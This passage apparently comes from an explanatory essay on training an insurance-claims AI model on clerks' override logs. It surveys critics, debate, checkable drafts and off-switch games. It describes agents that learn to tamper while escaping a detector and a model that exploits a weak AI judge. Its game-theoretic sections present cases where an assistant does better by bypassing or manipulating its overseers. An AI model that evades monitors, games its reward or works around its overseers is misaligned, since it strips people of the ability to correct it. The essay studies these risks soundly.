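of all errors, fewer than before. If training then teaches the assistant to avoid the kinds of mistakes the critic notices, and the critic flags only a fifth of the errors that remain, detection drops to 34 percent. These numbers are invented, but filters backfired in a similar way when chatbots learned from the harmful conversations that a filter had let through.

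Debate gives the critic an opponent, with the two models arguing for different answers and the reviewer picking a winner. The hope is that exposing a false claim is easier than defending it. If one model cites an engineer's assessment of the kitchen floor, the other can point out that the file contains no such assessment, which the clerk can confirm in a minute. Debate might even help with Ben, because a model arguing for payment has an incentive to quote the exception he has forgotten. It would help less with disputes that depend on the clerk's own judgment, where the more persuasive model may win.

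Kenton and colleagues found that a model trained without a critic learned to exploit a weaker AI judge, and that debate training reduced this problem. Their judge was software, so workload didn't affect its attention, but a clerk with forty files waiting may not read either side's argument. People in Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations were also poor at noticing inaccurate claims.

A developer can also train the assistant to write drafts that are easy to check. The reward then depends on both whether the decision is correct and whether a weaker model, or a person with little time, can confirm it from the file. A denial that is easy to check would name the page with the photograph and quote the exclusion. This training would discourage output like the tangled programs that Wen and colleagues' reviewers struggled through.

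However, a letter can contain only true, easily checked statements and still leave out the plumber's invoice. The insurer would need to know the right decision for at least some training claims, so that an easily checked but wrong draft loses points. Checkability can therefore supplement audits but can't replace them.

### Keeping overrides for evaluation

The simplest way to stop a model from learning to avoid overrides is to leave them out of training. The insurer would still record overrides and use them to evaluate each new version, but it would train the model on audited decisions or on claims that experts had assessed without seeing the model's draft.

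Farquhar and colleagues argue that an agent trained against a monitor may learn to do the unwanted thing without being noticed. They compare a weak monitor to a weak antibiotic that selects for resistant bacteria. Their loan experiment only partly supports this. At one point they accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that it encouraged mentions of nationality, and the model still hid nationality in its tone. They think the model was already inclined not to mention it. The incentive to use nationality came from the loan decision, and the monitor seems to have had little effect.

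The apple-collecting agents are a clearer case. Uesato and colleagues trained a detector that caught every episode of tampering by an agent that was not in its training data. They then used it to penalize a new agent and to end any episode in which it put the probability of tampering above 50 percent. The new agent learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time. It tampered in 84 percent of episodes, slightly more than without the detector, and escaped detection in 46 percent. The detector had worked well for measurement but became unreliable once it was part of the reward.

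Clerks might hold up better than a fixed detector because they can learn. But the insurer would lose valuable data if it didn't train on what they write. When Ana corrects a denial, her version shows the model what to do on a claim it got wrong, which is the kind of example that made DAgger effective. The override log is also much cheaper than expert labels and keeps up with changes in contracts and prices. Cursor's agents improved with training on users' reactions, and a company that refused to train this way might fall behind one that did.

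Using overrides only for evaluation also leaves some pressure, though much less than training on them does. If the insurer builds ten versions of the model and releases the one that clerks override least, it may still pick the most persuasive one. That choice passes at most $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits of information from the override log to the model, while training on thousands of corrections can pass on far more. The pressure grows if engineers keep adjusting the model until its override rate falls.

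As a compromise, the insurer could train on overrides from some clerks and evaluate the model on overrides from others, whose records are kept out of training. This would reveal a model that had learned the habits of particular people, such as agreeing with Ben. It wouldn't reveal errors that both groups overlook, like those involving the exclusion at the back of the contract. The insurer could also train on the content of audited corrections without counting overrides as penalties. This keeps the most useful part of the log but requires audits.

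### An agent that has a reason to accept overrides

The methods so far change what training rewards. A different line of work asks when an agent that pursues a goal would accept an override by its own calculation. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study a robot that wants to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off. If $U$ is the action's value to the person and $\pi^H(U)$ is the probability that the person allows it, the advantage of waiting is

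$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi^H(U)\,U\big] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}.$$

Suppose the assistant estimates a 70 percent chance that paying a claim is right, worth +10, and a 30 percent chance that it is wrong, worth −10. Paying at once is worth 4 on average. A clerk who always decides correctly would allow the good payments and stop the bad ones, so waiting for the clerk is worth 7, and $\Delta = 7 - 4 = 3$. If the clerk is right 80 percent of the time, waiting is worth $0.7 \times 0.8 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 0.2 \times 10 = 5$, which is still better than paying at once. If the clerk is right only 60 percent of the time, waiting is worth 3, and the assistant does better by bypassing the clerk and paying at once.

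When the stakes are equal on both sides, the assistant should wait if the clerk is more likely to be right than it is. An assistant that is 95 percent sure would therefore bypass a clerk who is right 80 percent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a perfectly rational person is never worse than not waiting, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. They also give an example in which deferring would be foolish, a self-driving car that lets the toddler it is taking to preschool switch it off.

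*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human mistakes, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) notes that a robot has less incentive to defer if it is too certain of what an irrational person wants.

The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their example, a person wants to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code suits the old or the new version. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

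| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person can't tell which code it has and does best by letting the code run only on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The best joint plan is for the assistant to run old code without asking and wait only when it has new code, which raises the average to 7/4. The assistant should therefore sometimes bypass the person, even though both want the same thing and the person is perfectly rational. Garber and colleagues also prove that giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less. If the assistant can pass on everything it knows, it can always defer. This is a good argument for drafts that show clerks the evidence.

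These results apply to idealized agents that calculate expected values and aim for what the person wants. In the game, an override gives such an agent useful information about that goal. A language model trained to lower its override rate has a different objective, which penalizes each override.

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, a theoretical preprint, analyzes agents for which an override is only a loss. Clark calls an agent's goal settled if the agent sees no corrective value in being overridden. It is sure of its goal and doesn't expect people to catch its mistakes in pursuing it. Suppose the agent expects to achieve $X^*$ if nobody intervenes, the chance of an override is $v$, and an override costs $L$ on average. It then expects to achieve

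$$X^* - vL.$$

If an agent loses something on average from overrides, it gains from a lower override probability $v$, whatever its goal. With $X^* = 100$, $v = 5$ percent and $L = 60$, it loses 3 on average, and halving the probability would gain it 1.5. But the agent can still do better to comply. Suppose an attempt to influence its overseers reduces its payoff by 0.2, works half the time and has a 2 percent chance of making an override certain, which would raise its expected loss from 3 to 60. The expected gain from the attempt is then $0.5 \times 1.5 - 0.2 - 0.02 \times 57 = -0.59$. Clark accepts that the argument establishes an incentive but can't be used to predict behavior.

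Clark's more original claim is that a benevolent goal doesn't remove this incentive. An agent that values human welfare has strong reason not to harm humanity, but it could still manipulate the few people who can override it. If it simply adds up everyone's welfare, the harm to a few thousand overseers is small compared with the benefits to billions. The claim fails for goals that rule out violating the overseers' autonomy, or that count losing control over the AI as a harm to everyone. Clark also concedes that nobody knows whether trained systems have such settled goals.

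An agent can be sure of its goal without being settled. An assistant could be certain that it should pay valid claims and still have reason to keep the clerks involved if it expected to misread some files and the clerks to notice. Clark cites earlier critics whose work suggests that the remaining conditions are hard to meet. Carey showed that an agent with wrong beliefs about people's values or rationality can resist correction even in a framework designed to prevent it. Milli and colleagues found that an agent with a good model of an imperfect person can serve that person better by sometimes disobeying.

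Nobody in this debate tested a model trained on overrides, so the debate applies to override logs only by analogy. A plain override penalty treats corrections much as Clark's settled agent does, because the penalty is the same whether the clerk fixed a real error or spoiled a correct draft. Penalties based on audits remove that equal treatment from the reward.
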